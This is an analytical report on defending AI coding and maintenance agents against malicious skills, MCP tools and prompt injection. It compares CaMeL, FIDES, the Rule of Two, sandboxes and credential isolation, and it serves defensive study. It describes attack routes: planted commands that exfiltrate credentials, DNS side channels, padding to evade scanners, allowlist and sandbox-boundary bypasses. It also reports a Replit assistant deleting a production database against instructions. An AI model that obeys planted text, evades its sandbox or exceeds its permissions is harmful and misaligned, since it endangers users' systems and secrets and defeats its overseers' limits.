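Registry vetting means a marketplace examines an add-on before or after publishing it. A pass means the checks used at the time found no reason to block the add-on.

Even basic vetting would have stopped many of the first malicious ClawHub skills. OpenSourceMalware's team found its first malicious skill within minutes, and many of the payloads were in plain text in the opening paragraph. Of these measures, vetting is the most useful in the ClawHub case because only vetting examines what a skill's first version does.

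ClawHub later added two scanners, VirusTotal and its own ClawScan, but between February and May 2026 Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two used much the same fake prerequisite as the original campaign. Another had 22 MB of padding after the malicious text, which made the file larger than many scanners will process. The remaining two were the financial-advice skill and one that drew agents into a cryptocurrency scheme. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

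*MalSkills* (2026) describes a detector that its developers ran on about 150,000 skills from seven registries. It flagged 620, and reviewers manually confirmed 400 as malicious. Of these, 262 were previously undisclosed skills in three registries that claim to run security checks. Calculating how often those checks fail would also require knowing how many malicious skills the registries had blocked. Reviewers did not confirm the other 220 flagged skills as malicious, so a registry that automatically blocked every flagged skill would have blocked those too.

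Ox Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* reports that nine of 11 MCP marketplaces accepted a malicious server without review and that only GitHub's managed registry blocked it. The company's *Shai-Hulud Outbreak Debrief* describes an entry in the official MCP Registry that delivered a payload from Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading attack on software packages. A listing in an official registry is therefore weak evidence that a server is safe.

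Vetting can also come from outside the registry. Koi's monitoring flagged postmark-mcp because version 1.0.16 behaved differently from earlier versions. That method needs a clean version for comparison, and most malicious ClawHub skills never had one.

### Proposals for signing skills and tools

Several proposals would bring signing and change detection to agents. An early one, *ETDI* (2025), addresses tools that a provider alters after the user has approved them. According to the paper, clients typically don't recheck a tool's full definition on later calls, so the user isn't asked to approve the change.

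*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes giving each agent a certificate that contains a hash of all its skills and tools. The agent keeps its access only while the current hash matches the certified one, so adding or changing a skill invalidates the certificate. The hash covers the source code of open-source tools, but only the public configuration of closed-source tools, such as the name, version and interface. A closed-source version of postmark-mcp could therefore have started to copy emails without changing the hash, as long as the provider didn't change the version number.

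The certificate also stays valid when an agent's memory or preferences change. This is necessary in practice because the agent would otherwise lose access every time it learned something. But it also means that an attacker could plant instructions in the memory without invalidating the certificate.

*InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for communication between agents, uses signed credentials for both skills and tools. A tool provider first publishes the tool's address, interface and required permissions, then issues a credential to a particular agent. This would help with the name collisions that Anbiaee and colleagues studied, since the agent could check which provider a tool comes from, but someone would still have to decide which providers to trust.

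*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) lists a signing protocol for skills, modelled on Sigstore, as future work. The protocol would add a public log of every skill publication, which could make a burst of near-identical uploads from one account easier to spot. Aun and colleagues mention signed skill catalogues among the trust mechanisms that already exist.

### What a signed advisory would prove

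These proposals cover agents, skills and tools, but publishers can sign documents in the same way. A valid signature on an advisory would prove that the holder of the vendor's key signed that exact text. An agent could then detect the hypothetical copy of the PHP advisory with one wrong digit by checking the signature.

The signature wouldn't help if the vendor had made the mistake, as with PaperCut's incomplete first patch. It also wouldn't cover the pages an advisory links to, such as the altered upgrade page in the hospital example.

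An attacker could also give the agent an old advisory. A signed copy of PaperCut's first advisory would still have been authentic after the third patch came out, but an agent that relied on it would have installed the wrong version. Expiry dates or a signed list of current advisories would reduce this risk.

Authentic text can be wrong even when no attacker is involved. Aikido traced a made-up package name, probably a language model's mistake, that spread to 237 repositories as people and agents copied agent skills containing it. Everyone who copied it could have signed their skill honestly. The package didn't exist until Aikido registered a placeholder under that name. An attacker who registered it first could have run code on the machine of any agent that followed the instructions.

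Even a correct, current and properly signed advisory may be unsafe for an agent to follow. An upgrade can break a hospital system that depends on the old version, and the vendor cannot know this when it signs the advisory. The hospital has to decide which actions an advisory can trigger and which need an administrator's approval. Provenance can inform that decision, for instance through a trust label that records the source, but knowing who wrote an advisory does not justify giving them control of the hospital's servers.

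## Keeping outside text from choosing the agent's actions

An agent that reads advisories needs a safeguard to keep their text from controlling which tools it uses. Developers can train the model to resist planted instructions, which makes attacks fail more often. They can also build the surrounding software so that outside text never reaches the model that picks the actions. This protects the agent better but limits what it can do.

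### Training, marking and filtering

Model companies train their models to rank instructions by source, so that the user's request outranks a sentence on a web page. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods that leave the model unchanged. Spotlighting marks or encodes external text to make its origin more obvious to the model. Sandwich prompting repeats the user's task after the external text. Detectors inspect the text before the agent reads it, and some remove or rewrite anything that looks like a planted instruction.

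All of these defences rely on a model to judge text correctly. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, a model went by writing style and almost ignored the role markers, which suggests why this judgement can fail. Attackers who adapt to such defences usually get through. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which attacks defeated one combination of defences every time and 12 others with similar ease.

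### Success rates in 2026

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives results on a benchmark that Anthropic developed with the security firm Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes. TechFeed describes the benchmark as 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios that cover coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. Schneier (2026) quotes the card in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 on 0.2% of single attempts, and within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases. The rates for the previous version, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. Among other companies' models, Muse Spark had the lowest rate within 15 attempts, at 16.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol was at 20.0%. The ranking calls for some caution because Anthropic helped build the benchmark.

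In OpenAI's own August tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, instructions hidden in content that the agent processes succeeded in 3.77% of attempts, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Attacks that came directly from the user succeeded in about 0.05%. TechRepublic notes that these rates describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real break-in.

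An agent's measured failure rate can depend more on the test than on the model. In the Gray Swan benchmark, 0.5% of single attack attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded. But VentureBeat reports that in a coding environment, a Gray Swan tool that adapts its attacks succeeded against the same model on 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with Anthropic's extra safeguards on.

The best recent result is for Opus 5 as a browser agent. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 test scenarios. If those were a random sample of websites, as many as 2.3% of websites could still be vulnerable (the upper end of a 95% interval), and attackers don't choose websites at random.

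### One attempt and many

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 0.2%, that chance is 3% for 15 attempts, 18% for 100 and 86% for 1,000.

The table compares this formula with measured results. It also includes figures for two older models. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the figures for Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without safeguards come from VentureBeat.

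| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured | Calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |

The formula gives too high a figure in every row, and for Opus 4.5 the gap is much larger at 100 attempts than at 10. The attempts aren't independent, because the single-attempt rate is an average over easy and hard cases. Suppose an attack always works in five scenarios out of 100 and never works in the other 95. The success rate is then 5% after one attempt and after 100. Real results lie between this extreme and the formula's prediction. Repeated attempts do help the attacker, since the rate for Opus 5 rose tenfold between one attempt and 15.

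The assumption of independence can also be wrong in ways that help the attacker. Someone who learns from each failure will do better on later attempts. Someone who has a copy of the same agent can test texts in private and publish only one that works, as Khan could have done with his issue title for Cline. The 0.2% average does not predict how well that text will work.

If 1,000 hospitals use the same agent and it reads the same altered page, a text that works at one hospital will probably work at most of the others. A 0.2% success rate therefore means two break-ins on average, but almost none or a great many are more likely.

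### CaMeL: a plan written before reading

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing an agent between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads the outside text and has no tools. The quarantined model's answers go into named slots, and the privileged model can pass a slot's contents to a tool without seeing them.

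Planted instructions can still give the agent the wrong data, even when it carries out the right steps. Suppose the user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address. If someone has planted instructions in the notes, it may return the attacker's address, and the privileged model will send the document there.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced in 2025, closes part of this gap. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it handles a request to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder:

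1. The planner, a privileged model, sees only the request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the last email, extract Bob's address from it, send the reminder to that address.
2. A purpose-built interpreter runs the program. It stores the email in a variable that the planner never reads.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and has to return something in the form of an email address.
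4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email, so the address carries the email's tags. These tags, which CaMeL calls capabilities, record where data came from and who may read it.
5. Before it sends anything, the interpreter checks a policy. The policy might allow emails only to recipients the user already trusts, in which case an unknown address makes the agent stop and ask.

The planner finishes the program before anyone reads the email. Text in the email therefore cannot add a step, though it can influence which branch runs if the planner wrote an "if" statement. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity. The policies deal with the remaining problem of wrong data in a legitimate step.

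Unlike role markers, the tags exist only in ordinary software, outside the text that any model reads. In the GitHub attack where a stranger's comment imitated the markers between comments, a tag on the stored comment would have stayed the same whatever the stranger typed.

### FIDES: labels that follow the data

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), uses the same division between two models, but its planner works step by step and can choose to look at outside text. FIDES gives every piece of data a trust label with two parts. The integrity part is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the confidentiality part is the set of people who may read the data.

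When the agent derives new data from x and y, its label is the join of their labels, written ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y). For integrity, T ⊔ T = T, and any combination that includes U is U. For confidentiality, the join is the intersection of their sets of readers. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read x, and Ben, Carl and Dora may read y, then only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both. A label therefore never becomes less restrictive as data passes through the agent, unless a policy makes an exception.

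The planner's conversation has a label as well. If a tool returns data whose label would make the conversation's label more restrictive, FIDES puts the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can then do one of three things:

- pass the variable to another tool unread;
- ask the quarantined model a question about it;
- open it, which turns the whole conversation untrusted.

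Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels against two kinds of policy. One allows an action with consequences, such as a bank transfer, only if the decision to take it was based on trusted data. The other allows the agent to send data only to people who are allowed to read it. Developers can require both or, for some tools, accept either.

FIDES can also record how much information an answer can hold. A yes or no can hold one bit, a choice from a list can hold a little more, and free text can hold anything, including new instructions. A policy can accept a yes or no from an untrusted email while rejecting a paragraph from the same email.

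Both designs track the data itself and can miss what an observer infers from the agent's behaviour. If the hospital's agent downloads version 4.2 from the vendor, the vendor learns that the hospital was running an older version. Costa and colleagues accept this limit because a rule against all such inferences would forbid too much. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) describes a similar case in CaMeL, where the interpreter adds no tag because a branch of the program did not run. Most systems of this kind tolerate a leak of one bit.

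### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test such designs on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 user tasks and, in its original version, 629 security cases. The agent works in a simulated office suite, bank, travel service or Slack workspace. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo places the planted text where outside text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email. Ordinary code then checks the result, for example whether money was transferred.

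Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with a basic agent, with and without policy checks. Both used GPT-4o.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

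The policy checks stopped the attacks, since none succeeded even against the basic agent when the checks were on. FIDES mainly recovered some of the usefulness lost to the checks. Averaged over the four areas, the basic agent completed 84% of tasks without checks and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with them. A stronger model narrows the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES with checks completed 16 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent with GPT-4o's successor in the same role.

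AgentDojo counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks. The researchers reached zero by reclassifying these by hand, because they don't count an attack that changes some text without changing the agent's actions or leaking anything. They also labelled as untrusted exactly the fields that AgentDojo's attacks use, and a real developer can't know in advance which fields an attack will use.

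Willison quotes the CaMeL developers' claim that it "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, adapted CaMeL's published code and ran it on all 629 security cases. No attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%), compared with 59 for SecureClaw. Peters-Gill and colleagues, by contrast, call CaMeL's loss of usefulness on AgentDojo comparatively modest. A low score for CaMeL favors SecureClaw, and the adaptation may not have suited CaMeL, so the 30% figure is probably pessimistic.

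CaMeL and FIDES also need more computing. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than filters and prompt-based defences, partly because it writes whole programs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both designs to agents that operate a screen and reported a token overhead of 1.88 times for the CaMeL version and 29.6 times for the FIDES version. The FIDES version calls the planner again with the full history at every step.

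### An advisory under FIDES

Suppose the administrator in the hospital example asks the agent to check the advisory for version 4.2 against the hospital's inventory and update any server that needs it. Suppose also that someone has inserted a command into the agent's copy of the advisory to send the administrator's credentials to an outside address.

The request and the inventory are trusted and readable only by the hospital's IT staff, while the advisory is untrusted and public. FIDES puts the advisory's text in a variable, which keeps both the useful facts and the stray command out of the planner's context. The planner then queries the quarantined model for the package name and the fixed version.

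| Item | Label | Attempted action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stray command | Untrusted, anyone | Send the credentials outside | Blocked |
| Package name as free text | Untrusted, anyone | Install that package | Blocked |
| Package name picked from the hospital's own list | Untrusted, anyone, limited to the list | Install that package | Passes if the policy accepts a choice from the list |
| Version number | Untrusted, anyone, limited to digits and dots | Install that version | Passes if the policy accepts this format |
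| List of servers below version 4.2 | Untrusted, IT staff only | Report it to the administrator | Passes |

The stray command normally never reaches a policy check. The quarantined model might obey it, but that model has no tools and can return only a package name or a version number. If the planner opened the advisory and followed the command, the policies would still block the resulting action, because the decision would depend on untrusted text and the outside address isn't a permitted reader.

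The agent derived the list of servers from an untrusted, public advisory and a trusted, private inventory. Under the joining rule, the list is untrusted like the advisory and private like the inventory.

The two rows for the package name show how this design would handle the fake Sentry errors and Shmueli's altered documentation, where the attacker's package appeared as free text. If the package has to come from the hospital's own list, the worst outcome is the wrong existing package. A developer who asks for a new library has no such list, so someone would have to approve the package.

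The strictest policy, which requires every argument of an installation to be trusted, would block the genuine update too. A hospital could relax the policy for version numbers, take them from a source it trusts, such as a signed release list, or have the administrator approve each installation.

CaMeL would achieve much the same result by a different method. Its planner would write the whole program in advance, including the version comparison and the installation, so the program would not include the stray command.

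The linked page of upgrade steps is harder for both designs. CaMeL's planner can't write the program without access to the steps. FIDES can open the page, but every installation after that needs approval. Costa and colleagues similarly found that FIDES blocked most AgentDojo banking tasks that involved reading a file and following its instructions. They count about 44% of the banking tasks as dependent on what the agent reads, compared with 5% of the office tasks. Maintenance work is probably closer to banking in this respect.

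### A false value of the right type

Now suppose the tampered advisory contains no command and only says that version 4.1 fixes the flaw. The quarantined model returns 4.1, which has the expected format. The agent compares it with the inventory, finds that both servers already run 4.1, and reports that they are safe.

Even the strictest policy would not have prevented this, because the agent never tried to install anything. It sent a report to the administrator, which the policy rightly allows. The untrusted label is still useful if the report displays it, because the administrator can then see that the conclusion rests on an unverified source and check the vendor's release notes.

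Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a planted email can get the quarantined model to return an empty summary, which the agent will pass on. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* reports a visual equivalent with fake cookie banners, which additional checking models struggled to tell from real ones. Making those checks more sensitive caused too many false alarms.

A repair agent's patch is untrusted from the start because the agent writes it from a stranger's bug report. A policy can deny the agent access to credentials and require a person to approve the patch, but it can't determine whether the bug report is valid.

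Both designs also assume that the tools work as described. Kolluri and colleagues exclude poisoned tool descriptions from the attacks their system defends against. The extra line in postmark-mcp would have passed every check, because the agent sent a permitted email to a permitted recipient and the tool added the blind copy itself.

### Labels lost between agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that a system of several agents can be unprotected even when CaMeL protects each agent. They built one agent that read a database, another that sent messages, and a third that assigned tasks to the other two. The user asked for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside address.

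The first two steps went as planned, because neither planner saw the database. But the coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request, including the planted instruction, as coming from its user, and added an email to the outside address. The researchers call this boundary laundering. The same thing could happen at a hospital if one agent summarised advisories for another that installs updates.

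Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends trusted instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. In these tests, the defenses separated planning from reading but used no data policies. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, though only modestly fewer with the strongest models.

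The 0.2% is an average over a fixed set of attacks, so it understates the risk from someone who knows how the agents pass on their results. That person can target that step, as the researchers did.

### How often a person has to approve

CaMeL and FIDES pause for user approval when an action fails a policy check. According to Willison, CaMeL's developers admit that users have to write and maintain the policies, and may start to approve everything if they see too many requests.

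Kolluri and colleagues, some of whom also worked on FIDES, therefore count the approvals an agent needs. Their Prudentia system builds on FIDES and gives the planner information about the labels and policies so that it can avoid plans that would violate the policies. With OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for a basic agent that asks for approval before every consequential action. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals across all the tasks it completed and FIDES needed 36.8, but FIDES completed slightly more tasks (75.7% against 73.2%).

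The drawbacks of policy checks look smaller in this comparison. Many agents already ask a person before they act, and an agent with labels can skip the question when the labels show that outside text played no part in the decision. However, the researchers assume that people would reject every harmful request, and overworked administrators may not.

Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse a whole document. For an email with ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. This could do harm with the hospital's altered upgrade page, because an administrator who endorsed the page after a quick look would make the added step trusted along with the genuine ones. If asked separately about sending credentials, the administrator might have found the request odd.

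Microsoft combines labels with other defences. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists FIDES alongside spotlighting, hardened standing instructions and a detector called Prompt Shields. The combination makes sense because a detector may notice a suspicious advisory that contains only false statements, while labels limit the damage from commands the detector misses. Costa and colleagues mention using a detector to upgrade a document from untrusted to trusted. The label would then be only as reliable as the detector, and they warn that such an upgrade can weaken the guarantee.

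### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Few developers will build a label system, so two simpler rules have become popular. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to send data out, all at once. An agent with all three can read an instruction to steal secrets, find them, and send them to an attacker.

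Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it changes state or communicates externally.

Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security* explains that if a task needs all three, the agent should work under supervision, for example with human approval of its actions.

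The hospital's patching agent fails both tests. It reads advisories from outside, can see the inventory and the administrator's credentials, and can send data out by putting it in the address of a web page it fetches. It also installs software.

Blocking external communication would satisfy Willison's rule and prevent the theft of the credentials. But that rule only addresses data theft, so the agent could still install a harmful package from an internal mirror or remove a security fix. The agent would still violate Meta's rule, because installing software changes state.

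To satisfy the Rule of Two, the hospital could divide the work between two sessions. One would read advisories and write a list of updates, without access to any server. The other would install the updates on the list and read nothing else from outside. But the list comes from untrusted advisories, and passing it to the installing session can make it appear trusted, as in the experiment with three agents. The division works if the list contains only package names from the inventory and version numbers, or if the administrator reads it first.

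A read-only agent that compares advisories with the inventory and reports to the administrator also satisfies the rule, because it has only the first two properties. Like any other agent, it would still report the false version 4.1. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reproduces a diagram that labels every combination of two properties "Safe", a stronger claim than Meta's stated aim of avoiding the most serious consequences.

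Counting the properties can also be difficult. Cline's triage agent read strangers' issues and could run commands, but the job it ran in held little worth stealing. A maintainer might reasonably have counted two properties and approved the set-up without considering the shared cache. The rules are still useful as a quick check because they need no new software and would have flagged many of the agents in this year's attacks.

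To remove one of the properties, a developer has to act outside the model, by withholding the credentials or closing the network connection, because an instruction not to use them would only add more text to the prompt.

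## Sandboxes, network limits and credentials

CaMeL and FIDES restrict which text can influence an agent's actions. A sandbox restricts the actions themselves, so it can limit the damage even when the model follows planted instructions. How much it helps depends on which files, processes, network connections and credentials the agent can reach, and on how long its environment lasts.

### What a sandbox restricts

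Limits on reading files and limits on writing them protect against different attacks. If an agent can't read a password file, it can't leak the contents. Write limits that confine the agent to its project folder prevent an attacker from using it to change the scripts that run whenever the user opens a terminal. Such a change could let the attacker regain control after the session ends.

The limits also have to cover every program the agent starts, directly or indirectly, or an installation script could avoid them by launching another program. Operating systems can enforce this by applying a program's restrictions to any program it starts. But a restricted program may still be able to act through a more privileged program outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* gives the example of Docker, a service that runs containers. A command that can send requests to the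 Docker service effectively has access to the whole machine.

Sandboxes commonly send every outgoing request through an external proxy, which checks the destination against a list of approved domains. Name lookups need the same control. Before a program connects to a website, it asks the DNS for the site's address. The network's DNS server forwards the query until it reaches a server that the domain's owner controls. A malicious program can hide a password in the name it looks up, and the domain's owner can put other text in the reply. A firewall that blocks all connections to an attacker's machines but allows ordinary lookups therefore leaves a narrow channel open in both directions. To close it, the sandbox has to refuse lookups of unapproved names or leave all lookups to the proxy.

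Credentials are safest when they never enter the sandbox. A proxy outside it can hold the real key and add it to requests that pass its checks. Malicious code in the sandbox can still misuse the service during the session, but it can't steal the key. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes this arrangement for Claude Code sessions in the cloud. The sandbox contains only a limited credential. When the agent uploads code, the proxy runs checks, such as whether the upload goes to the right branch, before attaching the user's GitHub token.

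Deleting an agent's environment after each job also removes anything an attacker installed there. InfoQ (2026) reports that GitHub uses short-lived environments for its agents partly for this reason. But deletion doesn't remove stolen keys or altered code that have already left the environment. For example, altered packages could survive in Cline's shared cache.

### Claude Code's defaults

Claude Code has a built-in sandbox for the shell commands that the model runs. The user has to switch it on, and it works on macOS and Linux but not directly on Windows. Its documentation gives these defaults:

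| What the sandbox controls | Default |
|---|---|
| Writing files | Only in the working directory |
| Reading files | Almost the whole computer, including files with cloud and SSH keys |
| Network | No domains approved in advance; the user decides when a command needs a new one |
| Environment variables | Commands inherit them, including any credentials they contain |
| A command that fails in the sandbox | Claude may retry it outside, with the user's approval |
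| A sandbox that cannot start | Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it |

The loose limits on what commands can read are tolerable only because the network limits are strict. A malicious command can read the user's cloud keys, but at first it has no approved address to send them to. If the user approves GitHub, the command may be able to post the keys there. Anthropic warns about such broad approvals and suggests blocking access to the credential folders, which the user has to do separately.

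The proxy also filters traffic by the site name a program requests and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so a program may be able to reach a different site under an approved name. The documentation doesn't mention DNS lookups. According to Anthropic's 2025 description, all internet traffic passes through the proxy. If so, a command couldn't query the DNS directly, but a team that relies on this should test it.

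The last default in the table is the most worrying for a company. If a Linux machine lacks a required package, a developer may overlook the warning and work for months without a sandbox. Administrators can make Claude Code refuse to start in that case and also forbid retries outside the sandbox.

According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, MCP servers and hooks (commands that the harness runs automatically at set points) run outside this sandbox. It therefore probably wouldn't have stopped the altered project settings that downloaded a backdoor at the cryptocurrency firms when the agent started. To cover MCP servers and hooks too, a user can run all of Claude Code inside a separate sandbox program, a container or a virtual machine. A virtual machine isolates the agent most strongly because it has its own kernel, the core of the operating system. Anthropic says the built-in sandbox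 alone isn't enough for fully unattended work.

On Linux, the separate program decides at launch which sensitive project files to protect from changes, so it doesn't protect such files in a repository that the agent downloads later in the session.

In its announcement, Anthropic reported that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. It didn't report how many attacks sandboxing stopped or whether employees read the remaining prompts more carefully. The announcement also says that even a successful prompt injection is "fully isolated", but the current documentation calls the sandbox "not a complete isolation boundary", which fits the default settings better.

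### Earlier attacks against these controls

Some of the attacks and demonstrations from earlier sections would have failed under one of these controls. Others would have passed all of them.

| Case | How the harm travelled | Control that could have limited it |
|---|---|---|
| 0DIN's repository | A command arrived in a DNS answer and opened a connection to the researchers | Egress rules for both lookups and connections |
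| NVIDIA's library | A delay left the environment in the finished code | Write protection for instruction files; review of the code itself |
| Cline | A shared cache led to publishing credentials | Separate caches; credentials that expire |
| Gemini CLI's triage agent | The agent put its credentials in an issue | No credentials in the agent's environment |
| Fake Sentry errors | A package ran with the developer's privileges | Credentials out of reach; egress rules |
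| postmark-mcp | A blind copy went out through the approved email service | None of these |
| Advisory with a false version number | The agent reported vulnerable servers as safe | None of these |

The access that 0DIN's researchers gained in June 2026 could have exposed source code, browser sessions, and GitHub and cloud credentials, according to eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026).

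A firewall that checked only connections could have blocked the final connection to the researchers' server, but the command would still have arrived through the lookup. A different command could have damaged the project or sent secrets out through further lookups. If lookups were restricted too, an attacker would have to put the harmful code in the repository or on an approved site. The repository still wouldn't be safe, but scanners and reviewers would have a chance to find the code.

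Turning off internet access made no difference in NVIDIA's test, because a set-up script had apparently fetched the library before the agent started work. The harmful edit then left the sandbox in the code change, the one output the developer wanted. NVIDIA recommends pinning exact versions of dependencies and watching AGENTS.md for unexpected changes. A sandbox could also make instruction files read-only, but the rule would have to cover files that don't exist yet, because the library in NVIDIA's test created its own. Anthropic similarly warns that any of its sandbox setups with a writable project folder leaves the code open to changes.

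The attack on Cline worked because the attacker's code could reach publishing credentials. The credentials also lasted too long, since the surviving npm token still worked eight days after Cline removed the triage agent. A credential that expired at the end of each nightly job would have been useless by then, although an attacker already inside the job could have published something that night.

LiteLLM lost a publishing token in a similar way in March 2026. According to Help Net Security, an automated attacker took the token through a compromised GitHub Actions setup for Trivy, a security scanner, and used it to publish two altered versions of LiteLLM.

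Egress rules would not have stopped postmark-mcp, because the blind copy presumably travelled in the same request as the genuine email, to a service the user had approved. The attack with the false version number also works without opening a forbidden file or connection.

### A job that can only propose changes

One remedy for cases like Cline's is to divide the job. One step reads text from strangers and proposes changes, without access to any secrets. A later step has the credentials and carries out only the proposals that pass certain checks.

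GitHub has built a pipeline of this kind, called Agentic Workflows. Its designers assume that an agent will try to read, change and send things it shouldn't, as GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains. GitHub's *Security Architecture* gives the technical details. A typical run has five stages:

1. Ordinary software cleans up the issue or comment that started the job. For instance, it removes links to unapproved sites and cuts off very long text.
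2. The agent works in a container with read-only access to the repository. A proxy outside the container holds the key for the language model, and a gateway holds the keys for MCP servers. A firewall limits web traffic to approved domains.
3. The agent saves its proposed comments, issues or pull requests as files. Nothing changes on GitHub yet.
4. After the agent has finished, fixed rules check what kinds of change it proposed and how many, and remove credentials from the text. A project might allow three pull requests per run. A second agent, also without write access, looks for leaked secrets and malicious code.
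5. Separate jobs carry out the approved changes, each with only the permissions it needs.

Under this design, the Gemini CLI triage agent would have had no credentials to expose. Khan's helper package could still have run inside Cline's triage job, but it would have found no API key to steal. It might have been able to use the language model at the project's expense until the job ended, because GitHub cautions that the proxy isn't a barrier against other code in the agent's container.

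GitHub's design checks the files that pass from the agent to the later jobs. A cache shared between the agent and those jobs would be a second, unchecked path, so a project that adds one could recreate Cline's problem.

The second agent is probably the weakest check, since it is a model judging material an attacker may have shaped. The judges that Trad and colleagues tested missed many malicious patches. GitHub lets projects decide whether a finding blocks the change or sends it to a person. The fixed rules are more dependable, but they can't determine whether a patch is correct, so a harmful pull request can still reach a maintainer who is in a hurry. GitHub's two descriptions include no results from attacks on the complete pipeline. The argument for the pipeline is based on its structure, which does remove the most valuable things an attacker could steal.

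GitHub acknowledges that an agent without secrets is less useful. Coding work needs compilers, scripts and other tools, and downloading them inside the container would mean approving more domains. As a compromise, GitHub gives the agent mostly read-only access to programs already on the host machine.

If the hospital splits its patching into a reading session and an installing session, as the Rule of Two suggests, it can also limit the credentials. The installing session could get a credential that works only on the two affected servers and expires after ten minutes.

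Withholding credentials also helps when no attacker is involved. Help Net Security describes a 2025 case in which a coding assistant on the Replit platform deleted a production database despite instructions to change nothing. Read-only credentials would have prevented the deletion.

### Approval prompts and command allowlists

Anthropic gives approval fatigue, in which users stop reading an agent's requests closely, as a reason for building its sandbox.

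Even a careful user may not have enough information to decide whether to approve a command. In 0DIN's demonstration, a prompt would have shown an ordinary command to initialise a package. According to Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents*, 0DIN recommends that agents show what a command will execute. This would help with a script stored on the machine, but it is harder to do when the script fetches its instructions from the internet, because the attacker's server can return harmless instructions during the check and different ones afterwards.

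Approval prompts stop some attacks, including some that used fake Sentry errors. They probably work best for actions that are rare enough for a request to seem unusual.

An allowlist reduces approval prompts by letting the agent run certain commands without asking. But an allowed command can do different things depending on the environment it runs in. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail* describes such a flaw in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Before version 2.3, some commands built into the shell ran without approval even though they weren't on the allowlist. Planted instructions could lead the agent to use them to change environment variables, which other programs read as settings, and this could alter what a trusted command did.

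The user would then not have seen a prompt for the trusted command either. Help Net Security reports that the allowlist made the attack easier because it automatically approved the commands the attacker needed. Aikido's demonstration against Gemini CLI also got past a short list of permitted commands.

A sandbox enforced by the operating system is more reliable here, because it restricts the running program regardless of the program's name or settings. But the agent must not be able to change the sandbox's rules. A 2025 flaw in OpenAI's Codex CLI, CVE-2025-59532, let the agent's output redefine the boundary of its sandbox. For this reason, Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to its settings files.

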